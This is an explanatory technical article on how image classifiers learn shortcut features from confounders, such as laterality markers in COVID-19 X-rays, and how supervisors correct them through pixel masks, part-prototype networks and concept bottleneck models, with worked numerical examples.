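# Human-in-the-loop debugging of image classifiers with concept bottleneck models and part-prototype networks

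## Why image classifiers learn the wrong features and how a person can correct them

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as a bird species or a diagnosis. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on examples rather than writing rules to tell the classes apart. They collect pictures, label each with the correct class, and run a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels. However, a network can match the labels by using the wrong features. If most photographs of seabirds show water, a network that responds to water will classify most seabirds correctly but fail on a gull in a car park.

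Human-in-the-loop debugging finds and removes such faults with the help of a supervisor, a person who inspects explanations of the classifier's predictions and marks what is wrong with them. An algorithm then changes the classifier to match these corrections. Some methods work on ordinary neural networks and have the supervisor mark the pixels in an image that should not matter. Methods that let the supervisor reject a feature, such as water in the background, for all images at once generally need a classifier built for inspection. The two dominant designs are concept bottleneck models, which score nameable properties such as "hooked beak" and predict the class from those scores alone, and part-prototype networks, which compare parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures. An ordinary network has no such scores or stored parts for a supervisor to judge.

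### How a confounder becomes a shortcut

Training searches for parameters that minimise the average loss over N labelled images, (1/N) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the network's output for image i, yᵢ is the label, and the loss grows as the output departs from the label. This average does not take into account which part of the image produced the output, so any feature that correlates with a class in the training images can lower it, even if the feature is not part of what defines the class. Such a feature is called a confounder, and a model's reliance on it is called a shortcut.

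*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy experiment to show how a classifier learns the wrong feature. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when shape and position were no longer linked, because it had learned position. At least three rules fit the original images (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), so a network using any of them would do well on more images of the same kind. Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same confounders, so a high test score doesn't rule out that a classifier relies on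 them.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, collects several reasons why training so often settles on the shortcut when a better rule is available. The shortcut may be easier to learn, or the relevant features may be noisier than the confounder. A large network can also memorise the few training images that break the pattern, which removes the pressure to learn anything better from them. The survey separates confounders that exist in the world from those that careless sampling creates. Waterbirds really do spend their time on water, so even a perfectly fair sample of photographs would contain that link. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection. Whether a feature is a confounder at all depends on the task: for somebody who wants to classify habitats, the water is the point and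 the bird is the distraction. Labels do not carry that information, and this is the basic argument for asking a person. (In causal inference "confounder" has a narrower meaning, a common cause of two variables, and the survey would prefer to keep the word for that. Many papers on debugging use the looser sense.)

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how much a shortcut helps a classifier on images that contain it and hurts it on images that don't. They took ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, defined 22 settings of JPEG compression, and assigned one setting at random to each class. They then varied how often an image received its class's setting instead of a random one. A weak link between class and setting did little harm, but as the link grew stronger, the trained networks scored higher on test images compressed by the same scheme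 and lower on the original test images.

Such links also occur naturally. In a web collection with billions of captioned images, Stojnić and colleagues found that pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. People cannot see most of these traces, so a method that relies on a supervisor to spot the confounder cannot remove them. Generic measures such as blurring and recolouring the training images do reduce them. Visible confounders also persist at scale. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that these models sometimes name an object that is not in the picture because the background is one in which that object usually appears.

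### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

In 2020 researchers published several networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way and examined what they had learned. In the usual training data, the 408 COVID-19 images came from a repository compiled from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore correlated perfectly with the diagnosis. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science department, that this worst-case confounding lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of any disease.

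The networks did well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked the obvious alternative explanations. Simpler networks showed the same drop. The drop also appeared when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so a labelling mismatch is an unlikely cause.

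To find the shortcuts, the researchers drew saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which. The two sources used different styles of marker. Because a heat map alone is weak evidence, the researchers swapped the markers between a COVID-19 image and a healthy one. The healthy image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the other image's fell by 5.63. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the COVID-19 image's score as much as the marker swap had, and only about four raised the healthy image's score more. The test used only one pair of images, but it changed the suspected cause directly, and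 the effect was large enough to leave little doubt that the markers mattered.

Better-matched data did not solve the problem. When DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on the Valencia images, where both classes came from one region, the networks again performed well on that dataset and poorly on the other. Curation may still help with particular confounders. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that the diagnosis could be predicted from sharpness and contrast in a popular dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

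The most important finding for debugging is that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Networks can also detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from unfamiliar hospitals. If these correlate with the diagnosis at both the old and new hospitals, a classifier that relies on them passes the external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. Such shortcuts seem to have caused little direct harm to patients, since DeGrave judged clinical use of these models to be "rare or nonexistent".

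Image classifiers learned the wrong features before COVID-19 and in other areas too, although the COVID-19 data were unusually bad. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes how Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a classifier for collapsed lungs. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, was 0.940 on images that showed a chest drain and 0.770 on images without one. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the classifier worked best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

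### The debugging loop

If test scores cannot show what a classifier relies on, a person has to examine how it makes its predictions. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice of responding to a model's explanations with corrections back to EluciDebug, a program for sorting email. EluciDebug showed users the words that had pushed a message towards "work" or "personal" and let them raise or lower the weight of each. Users came to understand the program better and adapted it to their needs more quickly.

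To debug an image classifier, a supervisor judges the explanation the classifier gives with its prediction, an algorithm updates the model, and the supervisor checks the new explanations. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) describes a bird classifier whose training images of one species, the crested auklet, all contain a blue square. The network stores the square as one of its prototypes, the image parts it compares new pictures against. It then misses auklets without a square and mistakes other birds with a square for auklets. A supervisor who sees the prototype can reject it without knowing anything about neural networks.

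One round of correction is often not enough. Deleting the prototype leaves the blue squares in the training images, and as Bontempelli and colleagues point out, a remaining prototype can then learn them during retraining. Their sessions end when the supervisor finds no more confounders, though some may remain undetected. The process also depends on explanations that accurately reflect the model's computation, because a supervisor who approves a misleadingly good explanation leaves the error uncorrected.

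Correcting one of a model's predictions does not correct the model. In a concept bottleneck model, a radiologist who notices that the model has missed a lesion can set the value for "lesion" by hand, which may change the diagnosis from benign to malignant. This intervention leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the same flaw returns with the next patient, as *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) argues. When a model relies on a shortcut, the concept values may all be correct already. For example, a model may correctly detect water behind a landbird but misclassify the bird as a waterbird because its final layer, which turns concept scores into a class, counts water as evidence for a waterbird. Removing this flaw requires changing how the model uses the concept.

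Supervisors can correct a classifier at two levels. Pixel-level feedback is a mask drawn on one image to mark which pixels should or should not matter. It suits any classifier for which one can compute how the output responds to each pixel, but the supervisor has to draw many masks because one that separates a bird from its background in one photograph does not fit the next. Concept-level feedback is a judgement on a whole concept or prototype, and it applies to every image in which that concept appears. For example, the blue square is a confounder wherever it appears. Bontempelli and colleagues therefore count one such judgement as worth several masks. This saving requires that the model have a unit that responds to the confounder and that the supervisor be able to recognise what the unit represents.

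### Test sets and measures

To find out whether a correction worked, researchers need images in which somebody already knows the confounder. Five collections recur:

- CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species, each with its species label and an outline of the bird.
- Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting CUB birds onto new backgrounds, puts 95% of training waterbirds on water and 95% of training landbirds on land.
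- MetaShift, by Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, sorts everyday photographs of 410 classes into 12,868 sets by context, so that researchers can, for instance, train a cat-versus-dog classifier on animals in some surroundings and test it in others.
- CelebA consists of celebrity faces, and the usual task is to tell blond from dark hair when only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men.
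- ISIC is a collection of skin-lesion images for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer.

Average accuracy, the share of all test images that a classifier gets right, is a poor measure of success on such data. Take an invented test of 1,000 birds with the same 95-to-5 split as Waterbirds:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 760 | 760 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 20 | 50% |
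| Waterbirds on water | 190 | 190 | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 972 | 97.2% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 97.2%, but it misclassifies four out of five waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, is 20%.

F1 measures how well a classifier handles one class by combining precision (the share of its "waterbird" answers that are right) and recall (the share of actual waterbirds it finds). The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the example, precision is 192/212, or 90.6%, recall is 192/200, or 96%, and F1 is 93.2%. F1 is low when a classifier neglects a rare class. A classifier that always answered "landbird" would be 80% accurate on these images but have an F1 of zero for waterbirds. F1 can still be high when a classifier neglects a rare group within a class, as it is in this example.

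Real classifiers also show large gaps between average and worst-group accuracy. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 97.3% average and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. The same networks scored at least 99.9% on the training images, even in the worst group. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, and the network fitted those without learning a rule that generalised to new ones. The researchers raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6% by training to minimise the worst group's error and penalising large parameters, but this required knowing the background of every training image. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires similar information about the test images, so it can only reveal confounders that somebody has already identified.

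Image classifiers designed for inspection can also learn the wrong features before anyone corrects them. Enouen and Galhotra measured 92.3% average accuracy and 71.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for PIP-Net, a part-prototype network. A concept bottleneck model they trained on CelebA had 76.2% average accuracy and 8.7% worst-group accuracy.

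## Correcting models by marking irrelevant pixels, 2017 to 2020

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) set out the principles behind EluciDebug, the email program that let users adjust the weight of each word. Under these principles, explanations should be accurate and complete without overwhelming people. Users should be able to make corrections through the explanation, see what each correction changed, and undo it. The program should always act on their corrections.

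In an experiment with 77 people, those who could adjust words labelled 47 messages on average, while those who could only label messages labelled 182. The group that could adjust words still ended up with better classifiers, with an average F1 of 0.85 against 0.77. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group's classifiers did better, so adjusting words helped most when labels were scarce.

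Unlike a word, which is the same in every message, the pixel at a given position may show water in one photograph and a wing in the next. Debugging methods for ordinary image classifiers therefore use explanations that apply to one image at a time.

### Saliency maps

Researchers compute saliency maps, also called pixel attribution maps, in several ways. The simplest way uses the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel's value. A large derivative means that a small change to the pixel would change the output a lot.

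Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, which responds to larger patterns than earlier layers do but still preserves their locations. It produces a coarse map of important regions and works only on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. LIME needs no gradients. It hides random combinations of image patches, records how the output changes, and fits a linear model whose weights show which patches mattered. This works on any classifier but takes much longer. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured 1.54 seconds per explanation for LIME on small images of digits and 0.000045 seconds for input gradients. The difference matters if an algorithm has to recompute explanations throughout training.

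However, when a classifier is very confident, a small change to any pixel may hardly affect its output, so the input gradient can be close to zero even at pixels the classifier relies on.

### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross and colleagues made the saliency map part of what training minimises. For each training image n, the supervisor provides a mask A, with Aₙⱼ = 1 if pixel j should not matter and 0 otherwise. The loss is

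L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong answers. Here yₙₖ is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network assigns to that class. The second term is the squared input gradient at the masked pixels, where xₙⱼ is the value of pixel j. The third term penalizes large parameters θᵢ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

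An invented image of a waterbird has four pixels, x = (1, 1, 0, 1). The first three show the bird and the fourth shows water, so the mask is (0, 0, 0, 1). Two small classifiers each compute a score s = w·x − 1.5 and convert it into a probability of "waterbird", p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With two classes, the sum inside the second term is log p + log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to the water pixel is (1 − 2p)w₄.

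| | Shortcut classifier | Bird classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weights w | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 2) | (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0) |
| Score s | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability p | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Cross-entropy, −log p | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Gradient at the water pixel | −1.27 | 0 |
| Squared gradient | 1.61 | 0 |
| Probability p without water (x₄ = 0) | 0.378 | 0.818 |

Ordinary training does not favor either classifier on this image, because their cross-entropies and squared weights are the same. With λ₁ = 1, the second term adds 1.61 to the loss of the shortcut classifier and nothing to the other. Training then shrinks the weight on the water and increases the weights on the bird to compensate. This is useful because the shortcut classifier gets the bird wrong when there is no water, as the last row shows.

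Engineers normally choose a setting such as λ₁ by testing which value gives the best accuracy on held-out images. That can fail here because the held-out images usually contain the same confounder. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal, which for the shortcut classifier above means about 1/8. They used 1,000 in most of their experiments. If λ₁ is much too large, the labels have little effect on training and the network does no better than guessing.

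The researchers tested the loss on Decoy MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner of each image. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Without masks, the network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With masks marking the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without squares. This shows that the penalty can remove a shortcut when the masks are perfect. The masks took no extra labelling work here because the researchers had added the squares themselves.

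A second experiment gives an idea of how many masks the method needs. Two rules fitted a set of tiny colour images equally well, one about the four corners and one about three pixels in the top row, and the network always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead, but this took about 1,000 masked images, or 5% of the data. Fifty were enough if every training batch included masked images.

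Ross and colleagues also tried a method that needs no masks from a supervisor. They trained one network, automatically masked the pixels where its gradients were largest, trained a second network with those masks, and so on. An expert could then choose among a handful of networks that rely on different features. On Decoy MNIST, the first repetition recovered the lost accuracy, but by the last one the network had started to use the squares again in some cases.

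### Turning corrections into training images

A supervisor who draws all the masks before training has to guess what the network will get wrong. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed asking for corrections during training instead, in response to the model's explanations. Their framework, explanatory interactive learning, extends active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the unlabelled examples that would be most informative and asks a person to label them. Their algorithm, CAIPI (caipirinhas are made with limes, and it uses LIME), works as follows:

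1. Train the classifier on the labelled images.
2. Choose an unlabelled image, predict its class and compute a LIME explanation.
3. Show all three to the supervisor, who supplies the right label if the prediction is wrong. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights irrelevant parts, the supervisor marks those parts.
4. For each marked part, make c copies of the image in which only that part differs. It can receive random values, for example, or the content of the same part in another image of the class. The label stays the same.
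5. Add the image and its copies to the training set, retrain, and repeat until the classifier is good enough or the budget runs out.

The copies are called counterexamples. If the supervisor marks the water in the four-pixel image, one copy might be (1, 1, 0, 0), still labeled "waterbird". The shortcut classifier's cross-entropy on this copy is −log 0.378 = 0.97, compared with 0.20 on the original, so ordinary training now discourages the shortcut. The procedure does not require a gradient, so it can also be used with classifiers that are not neural networks.

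On a version of Decoy MNIST with pictures of clothing, a network without corrections had a test accuracy of 48%. Adding one counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and adding five raised it to 86%, about the same as the gradient penalty (85%). However, adding five per image makes the training set six times as large. A program that made no mistakes stood in for the human supervisor, so the result is weak evidence of how well people would do.

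Corrections can also fail because of the type of model. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, an earlier version of the work, Teso and Kersting (2018) applied CAIPI to two linear classifiers on the tiny colour images with two rules. One classifier tends to spread its weights over many features, so it could keep using both rules, and counterexamples had little effect on it. The other favours a few features, and counterexamples clearly steered it towards the intended rule.

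### Diseased leaves and the gel beneath them

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, used explanatory interactive learning to detect a fungal disease in sugar beet leaves. They cut discs out of leaves, placed them on agar (a nutrient gel), and recorded them on five consecutive days with a hyperspectral camera, which measures many narrow bands of light, including some that people cannot see. Of the 2,410 samples, 504 came from healthy plants and 1,906 from plants the researchers had infected. Only about half of the infected samples showed visible spots.

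A convolutional network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 99%, which seemed too high for such a difficult task. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network used the leaf to recognise healthy samples but the agar to recognise infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar was a confounder because it reflected light differently under the infected leaves.

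A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a classification. The researchers made a mask for each sample that covered everything except the leaf. They then retrained the network with the loss function of Ross and colleagues, but penalised gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. They had no test images without the confounder, so they made some by replacing the background with a uniform value.

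| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average value of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average value of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The small loss of accuracy on the original images is expected when a network stops using a shortcut that works there. The corrected network did better on the altered images, where the original network fell to chance in one case. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because a uniform background is unusual and may have lowered the original network's accuracy for reasons other than the missing shortcut. The new Grad-CAM maps highlighted the leaf and often the disease spots, but this is weaker evidence than the accuracies because Schramowski and colleagues had chosen λ₁ by checking which value produced good maps.

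The correction did not fully work on ordinary colour versions of the same images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no value of λ₁ between 0.1 and 1,000 reliably stopped the network from using the background. Penalising a shortcut helps only if the images contain something better to learn. The researchers' explanation is that the hyperspectral network recognised the disease mainly from light outside the visible range, which the colour images don't record.

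The method also requires people to notice bad explanations. In an online study, Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people a simulated classifier whose accuracy rose in stages from 50% to 100%. Trust rose with accuracy among people who saw no explanations and among people whose explanations came to match the right rule. It did not rise significantly when the explanations settled on a wrong rule. The participants knew the right rule in advance and it involved only two pixels, so spotting a wrong rule was much easier than recognising that a classifier is using agar to identify a plant disease.

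### Why pixel-level feedback is expensive

The biologist's correction is a single rule, that the background never matters. But the loss accepts only masks, so the researchers had to encode this rule as a separate mask for every sample. This is manageable for round leaf discs on a plain gel, but much more work for birds among branches.

A mask does not carry over to other images because it lists pixel positions, not objects. If the next four-pixel photograph has water in the first pixel and the bird in the other three, the old mask, (0, 0, 0, 1), would penalise the classifier for using part of the bird but not for using the water. A mask still has some effect on other images, since a network uses the same parameters for all of them. That helps explain how 50 masks could be enough for the tiny colour images, although the irrelevant pixels in those images were always in the corners. In photographs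 the confounder moves and changes shape, and Bontempelli and colleagues argue that complex networks need a substantial number of masks before they improve at all. In their own test, masks on three images did not help IAIA-BL, a method that applies pixel masks to prototypes.

Asking for corrections during training reduces the work, because the supervisor marks only the errors the model makes. The work is still repetitive, and Schramowski and colleagues say the number of rounds needed is an open question.

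The main advantage of pixel-level feedback is that it works on any differentiable classifier, without redesigning the network or defining concepts. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six such methods. All six raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST, from 79% to between 97% and 99%. Results varied more on clothing images. The gradient penalty raised accuracy from 58% to 89%, but HINT, which rewards a network for using relevant pixels instead of penalising irrelevant ones, did not improve it. None of the six improved accuracy on ISIC skin images, but there was no version of those images without the confounder, where a gain would have been easier to see.

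In the same comparison, Friedrich and colleagues also found that a corrected saliency map does not guarantee a corrected model. They scored how strongly explanations highlighted the grey squares in Decoy MNIST. Training with the gradient penalty lowered the score from 23% to 0% for input gradients, the kind of map it penalises, but only from 60% to 32% for LIME. A supervisor who checks the result with the same kind of map used in training may therefore conclude too early that the model no longer uses the shortcut.

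Even an accurate map can leave the supervisor unsure what to correct. Teso and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights a red sports car. The classifier may be responding to the presence of a car, its type or its colour, and a mask cannot reject one of these and keep the others because they all occupy the same pixels.

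## Two architectures that predict through inspectable units, 2018 to 2020

A supervisor cannot use a mask to reject a sports car's colour while keeping its shape. That requires a model that predicts from units people can recognise. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the first part-prototype network, and *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the concept bottleneck model (CBM).

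Both groups mainly wanted predictions that people could understand, and they reported little about removing shortcuts. Their designs nevertheless became the basis for most concept-level debugging. Each design also has a large literature. *Challenges and Future Research Directions for Part-Prototype Models* (2025) reviews 53 papers, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 on CBMs.

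### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

1. The backbone turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. Chen and colleagues used the convolutional layers of standard networks, already trained on ImageNet, and added two small layers. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a 7 × 7 grid, so there are 49 vectors, each describing roughly one part of the picture.
2. The next layer compares each vector z with each prototype p, which is a vector of the same length. It computes the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)). The similarity is high when the vectors are close and approaches zero when they are far apart. The small constant ε keeps it finite when the distance is zero.
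3. Max-pooling keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. This is the prototype's activation, and it measures how strongly the stored part appears anywhere in the image.
4. The final layer multiplies the activations by weights and adds them up to give a score for each class.

Each prototype belongs to one class. Chen and colleagues gave each of the 200 species in CUB ten prototypes, so their network had 2,000. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker activated a prototype of that species' head at 6.499 and one of its wing at 4.392.

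In an invented example, the class "gull" has three prototypes, which show a beak, a wing and water. Each has a weight of 1, and ε is 0.0001. In a photograph of a gull at sea, the closest match to the beak prototype has a squared distance of 0.05, so the prototype's activation is log(1.05/0.0501) = 3.04. The table gives the other activations, and those for a similar gull in a car park.

| Prototype | d², at sea | Activation, at sea | d², car park | Activation, car park |
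|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.05 | 3.04 | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Wing | 0.10 | 2.40 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Water | 0.02 | 3.93 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Score for "gull" | | 9.37 | | 6.13 |

If "pigeon" scores 7 in both photographs, the network identifies the gull correctly at sea but not in the car park. The supervisor can see why in the table, where water contributes more to the "gull" score at sea than the beak or the wing does. Setting the water prototype's weight to zero removes this dependence, but "gull" then scores 5.44 in both photographs, below "pigeon", so the remaining weights need retraining.

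### How training creates prototypes

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet in stages. They started by training the backbone and the prototypes together to minimise

cross-entropy + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The clustering loss, Clst, finds the smallest squared distance between any part of a training image and any prototype of the image's own class, and averages this over all images:

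Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min(p in class yᵢ) min(z in image i) ‖z − p‖²

Minimising it pulls at least one part of every image towards a prototype of the right class. The separation loss does the opposite for prototypes of the wrong classes:

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min(p not in class yᵢ) min(z in image i) ‖z − p‖²

Because of the minus sign, minimising Sep pushes the nearest wrong prototype away. During this stage the final layer stays fixed, with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. If a gull resembles a pigeon prototype, the negative weight lowers its gull score, so training to classify it correctly also pushes the two apart.

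At this point a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any picture. The next stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of the same class. Each prototype is then the network's encoding of part of a real photograph, which a person can look at.

Projection could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the correct class leads by a wide enough margin. However, with ten prototypes per class, that margin is about 14 points, so the guarantee covers only very confident predictions.

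The last stage trains only the final layer. A penalty pushes the weights that connect each prototype to classes other than its own towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is not a gull, because it has a pigeon's neck". The researchers can then repeat the cycle.

To display a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarged its 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the training photograph and drew the smallest rectangle around the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, point out that this assumes the backbone preserves locations. They instead traced the similarity score back through the network to the pixels.

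ProtoPNet trains on class labels alone, without annotations of where the bird is or which parts matter. This reduces annotation work but also allows the model to learn confounders. Suppose that all training photographs of gulls show water and no others do. The clustering loss counts only the closest match in each image, which for the gull at sea is the water, at 0.02. The separation loss penalises a prototype only for resembling parts of other classes' images, and none of those contain water. A water prototype therefore does well on every term of the loss.

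Chen and colleagues noticed that some prototypes showed background. The training patches most similar to such a prototype usually came from several classes, so the researchers could find and delete these prototypes automatically. This works for leaves or sky that appear behind many species, but it would miss the water in the example, because all the patches most similar to it come from gulls. A person would have to recognise that water is not part of a gull.

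### How a concept bottleneck model classifies an image

A CBM's prediction for an image x is f(g(x)), where the concept predictor g turns the image into k concept scores and the label predictor f turns those scores into a class. Because f receives only the scores, two images with the same concept scores always have the same predicted class.

Models that predict through named attributes predate modern neural networks, which overtook the early versions in accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed a simple way to combine the two approaches. They resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and added a loss that trains each unit to match its concept's label. Training images therefore need both concept and class labels, but new images need neither.

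An invented CBM distinguishes gulls from pigeons using four concepts. Its label predictor is a single linear layer, as in Koh and colleagues' bird classifiers. For a gull in a car park, it computes:

| Concept | Predicted value | Weight for "gull" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked beak | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Webbed feet | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Grey wings | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Green neck | 0.2 | −4 | −0.8 |
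| Constant | | | −2.5 |
| Score | | | −0.4 |

The probability of "gull" is 1/(1 + e^0.4) = 0.40, so the model predicts "pigeon". A supervisor who sees that the bird has webbed feet can intervene by replacing 0.1 with 1, which raises the score to 2.3 and the probability to 0.91.

The table does not show why the model missed the feet. Perhaps most web-footed birds in the training images were swimming, and the concept predictor learned to use water as a sign of webbed feet. Water would then confound the concept rather than the class, and the supervisor would see only its effect on the "webbed feet" value.

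### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In the formulas, c stands for the correct concept values of a training image and y for its class. L_Y is the class loss, and L_C is the concept loss summed over all concepts.

- Independent training fits the two parts separately. The concept predictor minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and the label predictor minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y), so f learns from the correct concept values although it will receive predicted ones in use.
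- Sequential training fits the concept predictor in the same way and then trains the label predictor on its outputs, by minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)].

Suppose the concept predictor is bad at detecting webbed feet. With independent training, the label predictor still gives the concept a large weight, because webbed feet are good evidence for a gull in the correct concept labels it was trained on. With sequential training, the label predictor can learn to give the unreliable prediction less weight. With joint training, the class loss can also change the concept predictor, so the unit called "webbed feet" may start to respond to other signs of a gull. This raises accuracy but can make the unit's name misleading, a problem known as leakage.

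In joint training, the setting λ controls how much the concept labels count. With λ near zero, they hardly matter and the result is an ordinary network. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest class accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high. For birds, this was 0.01.

### Accuracy compared with ordinary networks

Chen and colleagues tested the long-held suspicion that a classifier people can inspect must be less accurate. They built ProtoPNets on six standard backbones and compared each with an ordinary network on the same backbone. On CUB, the ProtoPNets classified between 76.1% and 80.2% of test images correctly, and the ordinary networks between 74.6% and 82.3%. ProtoPNet was 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points more accurate on the two oldest backbones and 0.3 to 3.5 points less accurate on the other four. Adding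 the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, although a person then has three times as many prototypes to inspect.

For these results, the researchers cropped every photograph to the bird, which removed much of the background. On whole photographs, three individual ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7%. The main comparison therefore shows that prototypes can support accurate predictions, but shows little about how the network handles confounders in the background.

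ProtoPNet later proved hard to train well. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, by Moffett, Willard and colleagues, reports that ProtoPNet's results depend heavily on settings such as loss weights, and that comparing the angle between vectors instead of their distance made it much less sensitive to them. According to the *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (2026), this change raised accuracy on CUB from 69.2% to 78.6% on one backbone and cut the number of prototypes from 1,983 to 1,062, which also means less work for a supervisor.

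Koh and colleagues tested CBMs on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The root-mean-square error was between 0.418 and 0.435 for the CBMs and 0.441 for an ordinary network. The sequential CBM matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. Knee X-rays suit the method because radiologists use these same concepts to decide the grade, so the bottleneck discards little relevant information.

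The second task was to identify bird species in CUB. The ordinary network was right 82.5% of the time, the joint CBM 80.1%, and the independent and sequential CBMs about 76%. The joint CBM did better than the other two CBMs partly because it could adapt its concepts to the task, so its small loss of accuracy relative to the ordinary network doesn't show that the concepts kept their meaning.

The bird concepts came from 312 attributes that crowdworkers had marked in each photograph. These labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows showed black wings, for example, every crow received the label "black wings". They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had. The CBMs predicted these labels with an error of about 3%.

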